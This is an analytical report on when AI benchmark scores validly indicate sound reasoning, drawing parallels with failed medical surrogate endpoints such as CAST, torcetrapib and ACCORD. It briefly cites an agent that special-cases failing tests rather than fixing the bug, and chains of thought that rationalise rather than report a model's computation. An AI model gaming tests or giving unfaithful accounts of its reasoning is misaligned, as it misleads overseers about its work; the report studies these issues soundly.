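# When a Benchmark Score Is Valid Evidence of Sound Internal Reasoning

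## Surrogate endpoints and benchmark scores

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that a clinical trial uses in place of the outcome that matters to patients, because the measurement is faster, cheaper or easier to obtain. Some trials, for example, measure blood pressure instead of strokes, or tumour shrinkage instead of survival. Researchers then infer that a treatment improved the outcome because it improved the measurement. People who evaluate artificial intelligence make a similar inference when they take a rise in a model's test score as evidence that the model now reasons better. Medical researchers have developed fairly strict rules for when their inference is safe, often after getting it wrong. The question is how far those rules apply to AI.

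The drug pelacarsen is a recent case in which the medical inference failed. Pelacarsen lowers lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle in the blood. Human genetics has long supported the view that Lp(a) helps to cause cardiovascular disease (Campbell, 2026, *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*), so there was good reason to expect that lowering it would help. The Lp(a)HORIZON trial compared pelacarsen with a placebo in 8,323 patients who already had cardiovascular disease and high Lp(a). The drug cut Lp(a) by 78% on average, according to the American Heart Association's news release *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026), but it made no difference to how long patients went before a heart attack, a stroke, an urgent procedure to reopen a heart artery, or death from a cardiovascular cause.

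Suppose an AI developer retrains a language model with a new method, and the model's score on a set of 500 mathematics problems rises from 60% to 80%. The test measures only answers, about 100 more of which are now correct, and the developer announces that the method has improved the model's reasoning. Better reasoning would raise the score, but so would training data that happened to contain similar problems, or patterns in the questions' wording that give away the answers. The developer cannot tell from the score alone which explanation is correct. The pelacarsen investigators could settle their question by counting heart attacks, but the developer has no comparably easy way to measure reasoning directly.

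### The medical terms

An endpoint is a precisely defined variable that investigators analyse to answer a trial's question. The *true endpoint* is the outcome that matters, which in medicine is how a patient feels, functions or survives. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) call this the target outcome in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*.

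A *biomarker* is a characteristic that doctors measure as an indicator of a normal process, a disease process or a response to treatment. Examples are Lp(a) in the blood and the size of a tumour on a scan. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary shared by US health agencies, states that a biomarker does not measure how anyone feels, functions or survives. A biomarker becomes a *surrogate endpoint* when a trial uses it as a substitute for such a measure because it is expected to predict the benefit or harm. Only a few biomarkers are expected to become surrogate endpoints, according to PPRI's *Surrogate endpoint*, a glossary entry from a network of authorities that price and reimburse medicines.

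A *treatment effect* is the average result among people who received a treatment minus the average among comparable people who did not. Randomised trials make the two groups comparable by assigning people to them by chance. A trial that records both the surrogate and the true endpoint yields a treatment effect for each. In Lp(a)HORIZON, the effect on Lp(a) was very large, but any effect on cardiovascular events was too small to detect. A surrogate is useful to the extent that the treatment effect on it predicts the treatment effect on the true endpoint.

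Investigators accept the risk because true endpoints take a long time to observe. In one trial that Manyara and colleagues use as an example, the surrogate was the change in daytime blood pressure two months after randomisation, while the outcomes of interest were stroke, coronary heart disease, heart failure and death. A trial that measures those outcomes has to run longer and enrol more patients to record enough events. Between 17% and 78% of trials use a surrogate as the primary outcome, depending on the disease area and the definition of a surrogate. Relying on a surrogate leaves the benefit uncertain, and a short trial with few patients also gives little information about harms.

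The inference from surrogate to outcome is better supported for a second cholesterol drug, enlicitide. The US Food and Drug Administration approved this daily pill, which lowers LDL cholesterol, in July 2026. The FDA (2026) based its decision on two trials in 3,207 adults, and the primary endpoint in both was the percentage change in LDL cholesterol after 24 weeks. Campbell reports reductions of about 56% and 59%. The approval came before anyone had data on whether the pill prevents heart attacks. This did not trouble Kausik Ray, a cardiovascular researcher at Imperial College London whom Campbell interviewed. Treatments that lower LDL cholesterol through five different pathways have already shown cardiovascular benefit, so he expects the benefit of a new one to depend on how far it lowers LDL. Lp(a) had strong genetic support but no such treatment record, because Lp(a)HORIZON was the first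 outcomes trial of a drug that targets it. US regulators grade surrogates by how much evidence of this kind supports them.

### The AI terms

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a rule for marking the answers, and a model's *score* is the share of items it answers correctly. Like a medical endpoint, a score means little unless the reader knows how the tester obtained it. The score depends on the wording of the prompt, the number of attempts, and whether the model may run code or search the web, so two scores on the same benchmark are a poor basis for comparison if these conditions differed.

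A language model is a neural network that converts its input into long lists of numbers and transforms them through many layers before producing text. The intermediate numbers are called activations, and the model's *internal computation* is the process that transforms them. Many models also produce *written reasoning*, or a chain of thought, which is a series of steps written out before or with an answer. Written reasoning is easy to read and looks like an account of how the model reached its answer, but it is also text the model produced, so we need to check whether it matches the internal computation.

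*Interpretability* research checks a network's internal reasoning by reading and altering its activations, to find out what the network computes and which parts of the computation affect the answer. Researchers often propose a *circuit*, a subset of the network's components, as the mechanism behind one behaviour. For example, they might propose that a small group of components handles carrying digits in addition, then test this by disabling the group and seeing whether the network fails on sums that need a carry but still gets other sums right.

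With these terms the parallel between the two fields fits in a small table.

| In a clinical trial | In the pelacarsen case | In AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Pelacarsen | A training method, model version or prompt |
| Surrogate endpoint | Lp(a) level | Benchmark score |
| True endpoint | Heart attacks, strokes, urgent procedures, cardiovascular deaths | Sound reasoning |
| Trial | Lp(a)HORIZON | One comparison of two models, with and without the change |

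For now, *sound reasoning* in the right-hand column means reaching the answer by steps that justify it and that work across the whole range of problems claimed. The column is an analogy proposed here, and neither field has adopted it as a standard.

The analogy with clinical trials is slightly awkward in places. A trial's patients correspond most naturally to a benchmark's items, so a benchmark with ten thousand items precisely estimates the change in score but still counts as a single trial. Testing whether score changes go along with changes in reasoning requires many comparisons, however long the benchmark is.

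Another difference is that Lp(a) was supposed to help cause heart attacks, so that changing it would change the outcome, whereas a benchmark score is an effect of the reasoning it stands in for. Reasoning, when a model does any, helps produce the answers that are scored. The score is therefore more like a symptom than a cause. Symptoms can be good evidence, but one can also suppress or mimic a symptom without affecting the disease.

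### Claims about a system and claims about a change

The medical rules for surrogate endpoints apply directly only to claims about effects, such as "This change made the model reason better." "This model reasons soundly" is a claim about one system. People discussing benchmark results easily move from one kind of claim to the other because they cite the same number for both.

Medicine uses different types of biomarker to assess a patient's condition or prognosis and to measure a response to treatment. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group defines a diagnostic biomarker as one that detects a condition in an individual, and a prognostic biomarker as one that indicates how likely a future event is in someone who already has the disease. It classes surrogate endpoints as response biomarkers, which show that a response has occurred in a person after exposure to a treatment. PPRI also applies the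 term "surrogate endpoint" mainly to trials of therapeutic interventions, but notes that it sometimes appears in observational studies.

The same blood test can do well in one of these roles and badly in another. The American Heart Association reports that after Lp(a)HORIZON the researchers still urged everyone to have their Lp(a) measured, because the level helps to estimate a person's risk. "It doesn't change whether I think Lp(a) is a causal risk factor," Ray told Campbell. But he became less confident that lowering Lp(a) would prevent events, and he now thinks the answer depends on the circumstances. Perhaps the drug helps only people with even higher levels, or only those whose other risk factors are uncontrolled, or only after longer treatment. A fall in Lp(a) on pelacarsen did not show whether a patient's risk had fallen.

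Some invented numbers show how one of the two claims can be true for AI while the other is false. Suppose we could measure a model's soundness, meaning the share of benchmark items it answers correctly by sound steps.

- In one case the old model scores 60% with a soundness of 20%, and the retrained model scores 80% with a soundness of 40%. The score overstates the soundness of each model by 40 points, so it is a terrible guide to either system. As a guide to the change it is perfect, because both quantities rose by 20 points.
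- In another case the old model scores 60% with a soundness of 58%, and the retrained model scores 80% with a soundness of 58%. For the old model the score was nearly right. Someone who had checked it there, and then trusted the 20-point gain, would have credited the training method with an improvement that never took place.

The two claims therefore need different evidence. Supporting a claim about a system requires collecting many models, establishing independently which of them reason soundly, and checking how well the score distinguishes those models from the rest. Doctors evaluate diagnostic tests this way, using measures such as sensitivity (the share of true cases that test positive) and specificity (the share of non-cases that test negative). Supporting a claim about a change requires collecting many changes and checking whether the ones that raised the score also made reasoning sounder.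 A laboratory choosing between training methods needs the evidence about changes, while a hospital deciding whether to rely on a finished model has more use for the evidence about systems and will find the literature on diagnosis more useful than the literature on surrogate endpoints.

### Where the comparison already exists

Several researchers have brought ideas from clinical trials to AI evaluation. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed work on health; LLM stands for large language model. It starts from a gap, documented in several studies, between models' performance on medical benchmarks and their performance in use. In one of these studies, a 2026 randomised study by Bean and colleagues, models given clean, complete case descriptions identified the condition 95% of the time. Members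 of the public who consulted the same kind of model in conversation identified it 34% of the time, no better than people who had no model to consult.

Raman and colleagues attribute such gaps to assumptions that a benchmark makes without stating them. Writing $R_B(f)$ for the performance of a model $f$ on the benchmark and $R_D(f)$ for its performance in deployment, they split the difference into contributions from each assumption $a$:

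$$R_D(f) - R_B(f) \approx \sum_a \Gamma_a$$

They then relax the assumptions one at a time. Replacing the doctors' case descriptions with patients' own wording lowered accuracy from 95% to 83%, and moving from a single message to a conversation lowered it to 64%. These two changes, which account for 31 points, relax what they call task assumptions, which a better benchmark could remove. They attribute the remaining 30-point drop, to 34%, to outcome assumptions, which concern what people do with a model's output and which no benchmark can test by itself.

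The split is rough. It rests on a single study, and the paper acknowledges that the size of each step depends on the order in which the assumptions are relaxed. The last 30 points are also a remainder, so they include anything the two earlier steps missed. Still, if people's behaviour makes up a good part of that remainder, improving the benchmark would probably leave much of the gap in place. For that part, Raman and colleagues draw on the clinical-trials literature and recommend either measuring the clinical outcome directly or finding a proxy with evidence behind it. They also propose testing in stages, modelled on the phases of drug trials, and a standard card on which a benchmark's designers record its assumptions, though nobody has yet tested whether the cards help.

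Their example closest to pelacarsen comes from a 2026 study by Abaluck and colleagues, in which health workers used a language model to help decide which patients to test for conditions such as malaria. The workers had a higher opinion of the notes they wrote with the model's help, but they did not get better at directing tests to the patients who needed them. In the table's terms, the assistance was the treatment, and it improved the surrogate (the workers' opinion of their notes) but not the true endpoint (how well they targeted tests).

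Other work applies similar ideas to commercial products. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) uses the statistics of surrogate endpoints to ask when gains on a company's internal tests predict gains with live users. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) proposes a framework for evaluating conversational AI and cites some of the same medical literature.

In this work on health and products, the true endpoint lies outside the model, in a patient's decision or a customer's behaviour. Whether a score predicts that endpoint does not settle whether it reflects the model's internal reasoning, which has to be validated separately. Much of the drop that Bean and colleagues found could occur even if the model reasoned flawlessly, since a patient may leave out a symptom or ignore good advice. A score can also predict the endpoint without showing that the reasoning was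 sound. Raman and colleagues treat coding as a field where benchmarks do represent deployment, because one can run the program and see whether it works. That is reasonable if the aim is working programs, but passing tests is weaker evidence about the reasoning that produced the program.

No study appears to have collected many changes to AI models and checked whether gains in benchmark score went with gains in the soundness of the models' internal computation. This would require a definition of soundness precise enough to measure, and then a way to measure it that does not rely on the score.

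## What would count as sound internal reasoning

Anyone who wants to check benchmark scores against models' reasoning must first define sound reasoning, just as the pelacarsen investigators needed a definition of a heart attack before they could count cases. People who agree that a model should "reason soundly" can mean quite different things by it. The differences show up in a task as small as asking a language model whether 391 is a prime number.

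### Answer, written reasoning and computation

Suppose a model is asked whether 391 is prime. The correct answer is no, and the model might also explain that 391 is 17 times 23. The internal computation behind the answer and the explanation could have gone several ways. The network might have tested possible divisors or retrieved a factorisation from its training data. It might also have leaned towards "no" because most numbers are not prime, and found the factors afterwards. Evaluators often treat the final answer as evidence about the written reasoning, and the written reasoning as evidence about the computation.

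Final-answer accuracy is still the most widely used measure on mathematical benchmarks, according to the survey *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026). It is an imperfect guide even to the written steps. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' answers were right about 16 percentage points more often than their written reasoning. Research from 2024 found that this gap widened as models grew, but the newer tests found that it shrank in the best and largest models, so the answer may be becoming a better proxy for the written steps. A model can also submit a wrong answer after its written reasoning has established the right one, which *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) calls "answer decoupling."

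Inferring a model's computation from its written reasoning is riskier. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) explains that a chain of thought can be part of the computation, or a rationalisation that omits what decided the answer and includes steps that played no part in producing it.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) nevertheless argues that evaluators should judge written reasoning instead of internal states. One reason it gives is that outside researchers cannot see the activations of many leading models. This is an argument from convenience, which is also why clinical trials use surrogate endpoints. The other reason is that a single pass through the network has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot carry out a computation that must get longer as the problem grows. A model that writes out its steps reads each one back as input and can continue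 for as long as the problem requires.

On long problems, then, the written text probably helps produce the answer, but it may not help in the way a reader would expect from the words. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) cites a study in which chains of thought improved performance on certain tasks even when their content was invalid.

### Three meanings of "sound"

One candidate definition looks only at the page: reasoning is sound if the model writes a valid derivation. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) gives a strict version. Let $C_1,\dots,C_n$ be the claims given in the problem and $C_{n+1},\dots,C_{n+m}$ the claims the model adds. The chain is "hard-sound" if each added claim follows from everything before it:

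$$C_1,\dots,C_{n+i-1} \models C_{n+i} \quad \text{for every } i = 1,\dots,m$$

A chain can satisfy this requirement and still fail to address the question. "391 is odd, so 2 does not divide it" is a valid step, but it doesn't show whether 391 is prime. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* therefore also requires the chain to address the question and establish the submitted answer. This definition is attractive because people can check whether a chain meets it, and in formal subjects computers can too.

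Under a second definition, reasoning is sound if the computation uses the information that bears on the answer and works across the full range of problems the model is claimed to solve. For primes, the relevant information is whether the number has a divisor other than 1 and itself, not how often it appears near the word "prime" in the training data. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, similarly tie competence to how general and flexible a system's computations are.

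The most demanding definition requires a particular algorithm, such as dividing by each candidate in turn. Few people defend this requirement outright, but a definition of reasoning can impose it implicitly. Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on what the search has found. Taken literally, this definition excludes any procedure with a fixed sequence of steps, however reliable.

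Prescribing an algorithm would exclude other good methods. The school method for multiplying two $n$-digit numbers takes on the order of $n^2$ operations. A method published in 1962 takes about $n^{1.58}$ and looks very different, but as Levesque points out in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), it is clearly still multiplication. Millière and Rathkopf call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that a model's method lacks generality because it differs from ours. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block likewise argues that if Martians could trade with us and write for our journals, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds process information differently.

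### Accuracy, robustness and faithfulness

Soundness is easy to confuse with three other properties. The first is *accuracy*, which a benchmark score measures. A program that answers "not prime" to every whole number from 1 to 499 is 81% accurate, because only 95 of those numbers are prime.

*Robustness* means that answers stay the same when irrelevant details change. Højer expresses one form of it mathematically. If $\kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ is the model's probability distribution over continuations of an input $x$, and $t$ is a change that preserves the logic of the input, then the two distributions should be close:

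$$V\big(\kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid x),\, \kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid t(x))\big) \le \epsilon$$

Here $V$ is the total variation distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. The "not prime" program achieves a perfect result, $\epsilon = 0$, without using the number. Robustness proves little about soundness, though a lack of it is good evidence that the reasoning is unsound.

*Faithfulness* is whether a model's written steps report its actual computation. Nwadike and colleagues suggest testing this by altering a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. A model that wrote "I said no because most numbers are not prime" might be giving a faithful account of an unsound method. Another model might test divisors properly and then write out a textbook explanation it never used. Its reasoning would be sound, but an evaluator could not rely on the written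 steps, which are otherwise the easiest way to check.

### Five hard cases

The three definitions give the same result for ordinary examples but different results for unusual ones. The table tests the claim that a system can tell which whole numbers below 500 are prime, and the prescribed algorithm is trial division.

| Case | Valid written derivation | Relevant information, whole range | Prescribed algorithm |
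|---|---|---|---|
| Complete lookup table | Fails, unless it also stores derivations | Fails | Fails |
| Memorised proof | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Exhaustive search | Passes if written out | Passes | Passes |
| Rules of thumb covering every case | Passes if written out | Passes | Fails |
| Sound process that slips once | Fails on that item | Passes | Passes, apart from the slip |

**The lookup table.** Block describes a machine that stores sensible replies for every conversation a person could type in an hour. It would converse as well as a person, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers did all the thinking in advance. A program that looks up primes in a stored list of those below 500 is a simpler example. It is correct across the whole range claimed, but that isn't enough to make its reasoning sound. It uses the number only to look up an answer,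 and nothing it does during the lookup helps determine whether the number has divisors.

Sound reasoning can still use memory. Most people remember that 8 times 7 is 56 and work out longer products from such facts. Levesque describes a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. Someone who uses it repeatedly, with rules for carrying, to add a list of twenty numbers is adding in an unusually large base, while someone who uses it once to add two ten-digit numbers is only looking up the answer. Whether a remembered fact is a legitimate step or a shortcut depends on the claim, and the fact should solve only part of the problem.

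A model that recites a correct proof from its training data satisfies the first definition, which is a good reason not to use that definition for internal reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues note that memorised answers typically stay correct only when changes to the question are small and superficial. If an examiner alters a condition of the theorem, the recited proof may no longer apply.

**Exhaustive search.** Dividing 391 by every prime up to 19 determines whether it is prime, since any composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root. Each check bears on the answer, but some would still refuse to call the method intelligent. Block quotes the AI pioneers Newell and Simon, who held that the task of intelligence is to avoid an exponential explosion of search, and replies that human thought may only postpone the explosion long enough to be useful. Efficiency seems to be a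 separate question from soundness, but it does limit which numbers we can make claims about, because a search that runs out of time on twenty-digit numbers supports no claim about them.

**Rules of thumb.** Suppose a system knows a quick divisibility trick for each of 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. Every composite number below 529 has at least one of these as a factor, so together the tricks are enough to settle whether any number below 500 is prime. They first fail at 529 (23 × 23). The system's method is sound for recognising primes below 500 but not for recognising primes in general, and no test restricted to numbers below 500 would reveal the difference. Real networks can be messier. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes general mechanisms and cruder heuristics operating side by side in one model. Language models also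 do some of their arithmetic with overlapping rules of thumb.

Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance on a given occasion. Millière and Rathkopf apply this distinction to models with an example from modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. A small network had already formed a general circuit for the task, but answers memorised earlier in training interfered with it and caused test errors. The interference stopped when a later phase of training removed the memorised answers.

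Someone could excuse any failure as a slip, so the excuse needs a condition. Millière and Rathkopf ask whether the parts of the system that explain its successes also caused the failure. If the cause lies elsewhere, the competence may be intact. Errors that recur on one kind of problem look more like a gap in the method than a slip.

### Whether there is anything inside to measure

The second definition handles these cases best, but it assumes that a network contains something that can be sound or unsound. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) doubts that language models have an inner attribute called reasoning. He directs his argument at the psychologist Denny Borsboom's account of what makes a test valid.

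1. On Borsboom's account, a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores.
2. It is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning internally, as opposed to behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning.
3. Inferring an inner attribute from behaviour takes particularly strong evidence, and those who believe in the attribute have to provide it.
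4. Interpretability research has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as facts about Paris, the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, or addition. It has not found one for reasoning.
5. Researchers are therefore not entitled, for now, to say that benchmarks measure reasoning in Borsboom's sense.

Freiesleben would keep the word "reasoning" and define it by its relations to other abilities. Psychologists expect people's reasoning scores to rise with their working-memory scores and to be largely independent of their emotional intelligence. He thinks researchers have some justification for using the term for models if the models' scores fit a set of such expectations.

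A realist can accept much of this and reply that premise 2 is about a general faculty, while soundness as defined above is about how a network answers a stated class of problems. Some computation produces the answers about primes, and whether that computation depends on divisibility or on word frequencies is a factual question, even if no inner faculty deserves the name "reasoning".

Beckmann and Queloz draw on recent philosophical work for a test of whether an internal state represents something. The state must play a causal role in the relevant behaviour, and its use must help explain the system's success. They discuss Othello-GPT, a network trained only on transcripts of Othello games, which learned to produce legal moves even in parts of the game tree withheld from training. Li and colleagues found a record of the current board in the network's activations. When they altered that record,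 the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. This strongly suggests that the network keeps track of the board.

The reply succeeds only for claims of roughly that scope. Freiesleben already grants that narrow findings give realism partial support, and premise 4 still counts against broad claims such as "this model reasons soundly", which are the kind people usually want a benchmark to support.

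His alternative also has a problem, because a single shortcut could raise scores on several tests at once and produce the same correlations the theory predicts. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) extracts underlying capabilities from patterns in benchmark scores. It acknowledges that such data are purely observational and suggests that future work intervene on the circuits linked to a capability.

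Højer describes a language model as a function from a context to probabilities for the next piece of text. Training rewards the model for matching the statistics of its data and does not enforce logical rules, so in his view what people call reasoning is only statistical inference. But his description covers only inputs and outputs, and omits how the model computes one from the other. It also fits a correct addition program, which assigns probability 1 to the right digit. Højer is right that this kind of training does not guarantee logical consistency, which is a reason to examine particular models instead of deciding by definition whether they reason.

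### Whether behaviour is enough

Another objection is that nobody needs facts about the computation, even if they exist. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) defends "behavioral reasoning" as a genuine kind of reasoning that observers can recognise without understanding the processes behind it. The general argument that behaviour is the right level of description has four steps.

1. People credit one another with reasoning on the strength of what they say and do, without examining anyone's brain.
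2. Those who rely on an AI system care about what it will do.
3. Two systems that would behave identically in every possible situation do not differ in any way that matters to those people.
4. A definition of reasoning should therefore refer to behaviour and leave the internal details open.

Block's conversation machine is meant to show that identical behaviour can come from intelligence or from none. Ben-Yami argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. Levesque objects that nothing like it could be built. A table of answers for every list of twenty ten-digit numbers would need $10^{200}$ entries, far more than there are atoms in the universe, so anything that reliably adds such lists must be doing some form of addition. Block had anticipated the objection about size and replied that any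 logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a claim about the concept of intelligence.

Levesque's position is the stronger one for judging real models, if the behaviour in question is broad enough. Benchmarks rarely test behaviour that broad. Step 3 concerns every possible situation, while a benchmark may have a few hundred or a few thousand items, which a model can easily memorise. Even a convinced behaviourist has to infer how a model will behave on problems nobody has tried, and knowing the mechanism helps. For example, someone who knows that a system relies on eight divisibility tricks can predict that it will fail on 529 without running the test.

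Better behavioural tests help as well. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, describe two agents that each repair a faulty program. One writes in special answers for the failing cases and the other fixes the underlying fault, and both pass every test supplied. If $M$ is the score and $\phi$ the property of interest, then $M$ fails to identify $\phi$ whenever two agents $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ exist with

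$$M(\pi_A) = M(\pi_B) \quad \text{but} \quad \phi(\pi_A) \neq \phi(\pi_B)$$

Cherep and colleagues recommend studying the agents' sequences of actions and changing their surroundings to see how they respond. They see interpretability as complementary but note that its findings are hard to turn into general descriptions of behaviour. In the repair example, reading the edited code would be enough to tell the agents apart.

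### The working definition

In the rest of this report, a model reasons soundly over a stated range of problems if, for any problem in that range, the computation that produces its answer uses the relevant information and reaches the answer by steps that justify it. This computation includes any written steps it depends on. Remembered facts may serve as steps but may not replace the whole solution. An occasional error does not count against the model if the method did not cause it. This definition is a proposal, not an established standard.

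This definition leaves out resemblance to human thought, efficiency, consciousness, and whether the written reasoning is faithful. What it means to "justify" a conclusion depends on the subject. Mathematicians largely agree on what justifies a conclusion, but doctors reading the same case notes may not, so soundness will be harder to assess in medicine than in arithmetic. A real model may solve some problems properly and guess at others, so a study would usually have to report soundness as a share of items, as in the earlier invented example.

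## How trusted medical markers failed, and why some held

A surrogate marker can mislead even when the true outcome is as easy to recognise as a death or a broken hip. On several occasions, doctors trusted a well-studied marker and gave patients treatments that did no good or even killed them. The reasoning behind each marker was respectable at the time, so these cases are more instructive than ones caused by carelessness.

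### Suppressing extra heartbeats

People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that begin in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Survivors with more of these beats were more likely to die, regardless of how well their hearts pumped (Maloney, 1989, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*). Many sudden deaths begin with a disturbed ventricular rhythm, so cardiologists reasoned that suppressing the extra beats would save lives. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed them well. The manufacturers estimated that by April 1989 more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other.

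The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this reasoning. Its investigators recruited 2,309 patients, gave them drugs, and used portable heart monitors to see whether their extra beats subsided. They then randomised only the 1,727 patients whose extra beats had subsided, giving each either the drug or a placebo. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) records 56 deaths among the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide after an average of ten months, against 22 among the 725 on placebo. NEJM Clinician's *Final report CAST study* (1991) puts the final count at 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. A third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial until 1991, when excess deaths ended that part too.

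Because of the selection step, the comparison included only patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed, so a failure to move the marker could not explain the result.

In 1991 the investigators still described the mechanism as unknown, but later analyses pointed to ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment* (Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues, 1995) found that about 21% of each group had a cardiac event within a year, but that 55 patients died in the drug group and only 17 in the placebo group. It suggested that the drugs made otherwise survivable episodes fatal. *Interaction of baseline characteristics with the hazard of encainide, flecainide, and moricizine* (Anderson, Platia and colleagues, 1994) had reached a similar view. It found that the drugs raised mortality in almost every type of patient, but that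 the death rate was 7.9 times that on placebo after one type of heart attack (non-Q-wave) and 1.8 times after the other. Both analyses were done after the fact, so they are weaker evidence than the death counts.

### Building denser bone

The risk of fracture rises as bone density falls. In the 1980s, most treatments for osteoporosis could only slow bone loss. Sodium fluoride looked better because it made the body form new bone, especially in the spine.

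A four-year trial published in 1990 assigned 202 postmenopausal women with osteoporosis and previous vertebral fractures to fluoride or placebo, and gave all of them calcium. Fluoride raised median bone density by 35% in the lower spine and 12% in the neck of the femur, relative to placebo. But the fluoride group had 163 new vertebral fractures and the placebo group had 136, a difference that chance could explain. The fluoride group also had 72 fractures elsewhere, compared with 24 on placebo, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Only 135 of the women completed the trial, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. A later pooled analysis, *Fluoride for the Treatment of Postmenopausal Osteoporotic Fractures* (Haguenauer, Welch and Shea, 2000), also found that fluoride raised spinal density without reducing vertebral fractures, and that higher doses led to more fractures elsewhere.

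The likely explanation is that fluoride added bone of poorer quality. In *Fluoride and Bone*, an editorial published with the trial, Lindsay (1990) notes that fluoride enters the mineral crystals of bone and alters their size and structure, and that the new bone may be disorganised. A scan measures how much mineral is present, which is a fair guide to bone strength in untreated people, but fluoride changed the relationship between mineral and strength. Fluoride also seems to have shifted bone from one part of the skeleton to another, because density in the shaft of the radius, a forearm bone, fell by 4%.

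### Raising HDL cholesterol

HDL particles carry cholesterol often called "good" cholesterol. Higher levels of it are associated with lower cardiovascular risk, as Nissen, Tardif and Nicholls (2007) note in *Effect of torcetrapib on the progression of coronary atherosclerosis*, and low HDL remains a risk factor even in patients whose LDL cholesterol is well controlled. Pfizer's drug torcetrapib blocks CETP, a protein that transfers cholesterol out of HDL particles.

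*Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports the main trial, ILLUMINATE. The trial randomised 15,067 patients, all taking the statin atorvastatin, to add either torcetrapib or a placebo. After a year on torcetrapib, HDL cholesterol had risen by 72% and LDL cholesterol had fallen by 25%, so both trusted markers had improved. The investigators had planned an average follow-up of 4.5 years, but the trial ended after a median of 550 days, NEJM Clinician reports. Pfizer halted it when an interim analysis showed 82 deaths on torcetrapib and 51 without it, according to MDedge. The final count was 93 deaths against 59, and major cardiovascular events were 25% more frequent on the drug.

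Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007) sets out the two explanations available at the time: torcetrapib might have had a harmful side effect unrelated to CETP, or blocking CETP might have produced HDL that did not work properly. The drug raised systolic blood pressure by about 5 mm Hg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt, which supports the first explanation. However, the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose blood pressure rose more died less often. This makes it unlikely that blood pressure was the only cause, but the comparison was not randomised, so blood pressure may still have contributed.

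Later drugs helped separate the two explanations. Evacetrapib, another CETP inhibitor, more than doubled HDL cholesterol in a trial of about 12,000 patients. It did not increase deaths, which suggests that torcetrapib had some harmful effect of its own. But it did not reduce cardiovascular events either, and genetic studies found that people who inherit variants that raise HDL do not have correspondingly fewer heart attacks. A third CETP inhibitor, anacetrapib, reduced coronary events by 9%, but its effect on other kinds of cholesterol was enough to account for that. Probably HDL was a poor target and torcetrapib was also harmful for a separate reason.

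### Lowering blood sugar

Doctors monitor diabetes with glycated haemoglobin, or HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. Among people with type 2 diabetes, those with higher HbA1c have more heart attacks and strokes. Trial evidence also showed that lowering blood sugar helped with other complications. DeMets recounts in *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes* that tight control of blood sugar protected patients' eyesight in the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, which randomised 1,441 people with type 1 diabetes.

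The ACCORD trial (2008) tested whether aiming for near-normal blood sugar would prevent cardiovascular disease. It randomised 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and high cardiovascular risk to a target HbA1c below 6.0% or to a standard target of 7.0% to 7.9%. Within a year, median HbA1c was 6.4% in the intensive group and 7.5% in the standard group. The investigators ended the intensive treatment after an average of 3.5 years, when 257 patients had died in the intensive group and 203 in the standard group. A heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death occurred in 352 patients in the intensive group and 371 in the standard group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

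Nobody has found a convincing explanation for the extra deaths. Severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar) was about three times as common under intensive treatment, but among patients who had an episode, those in the intensive group did not die more often than those in the standard group. Within the intensive group, patients who reached lower HbA1c levels died less often, and the excess deaths occurred mainly among those whose levels stayed above 7% despite treatment. Perhaps the harm came from intensifying treatment in patients whose diabetes responded badly. ACCORD tested a strategy that combined many drugs, so it could not isolate the effect of any one of them.

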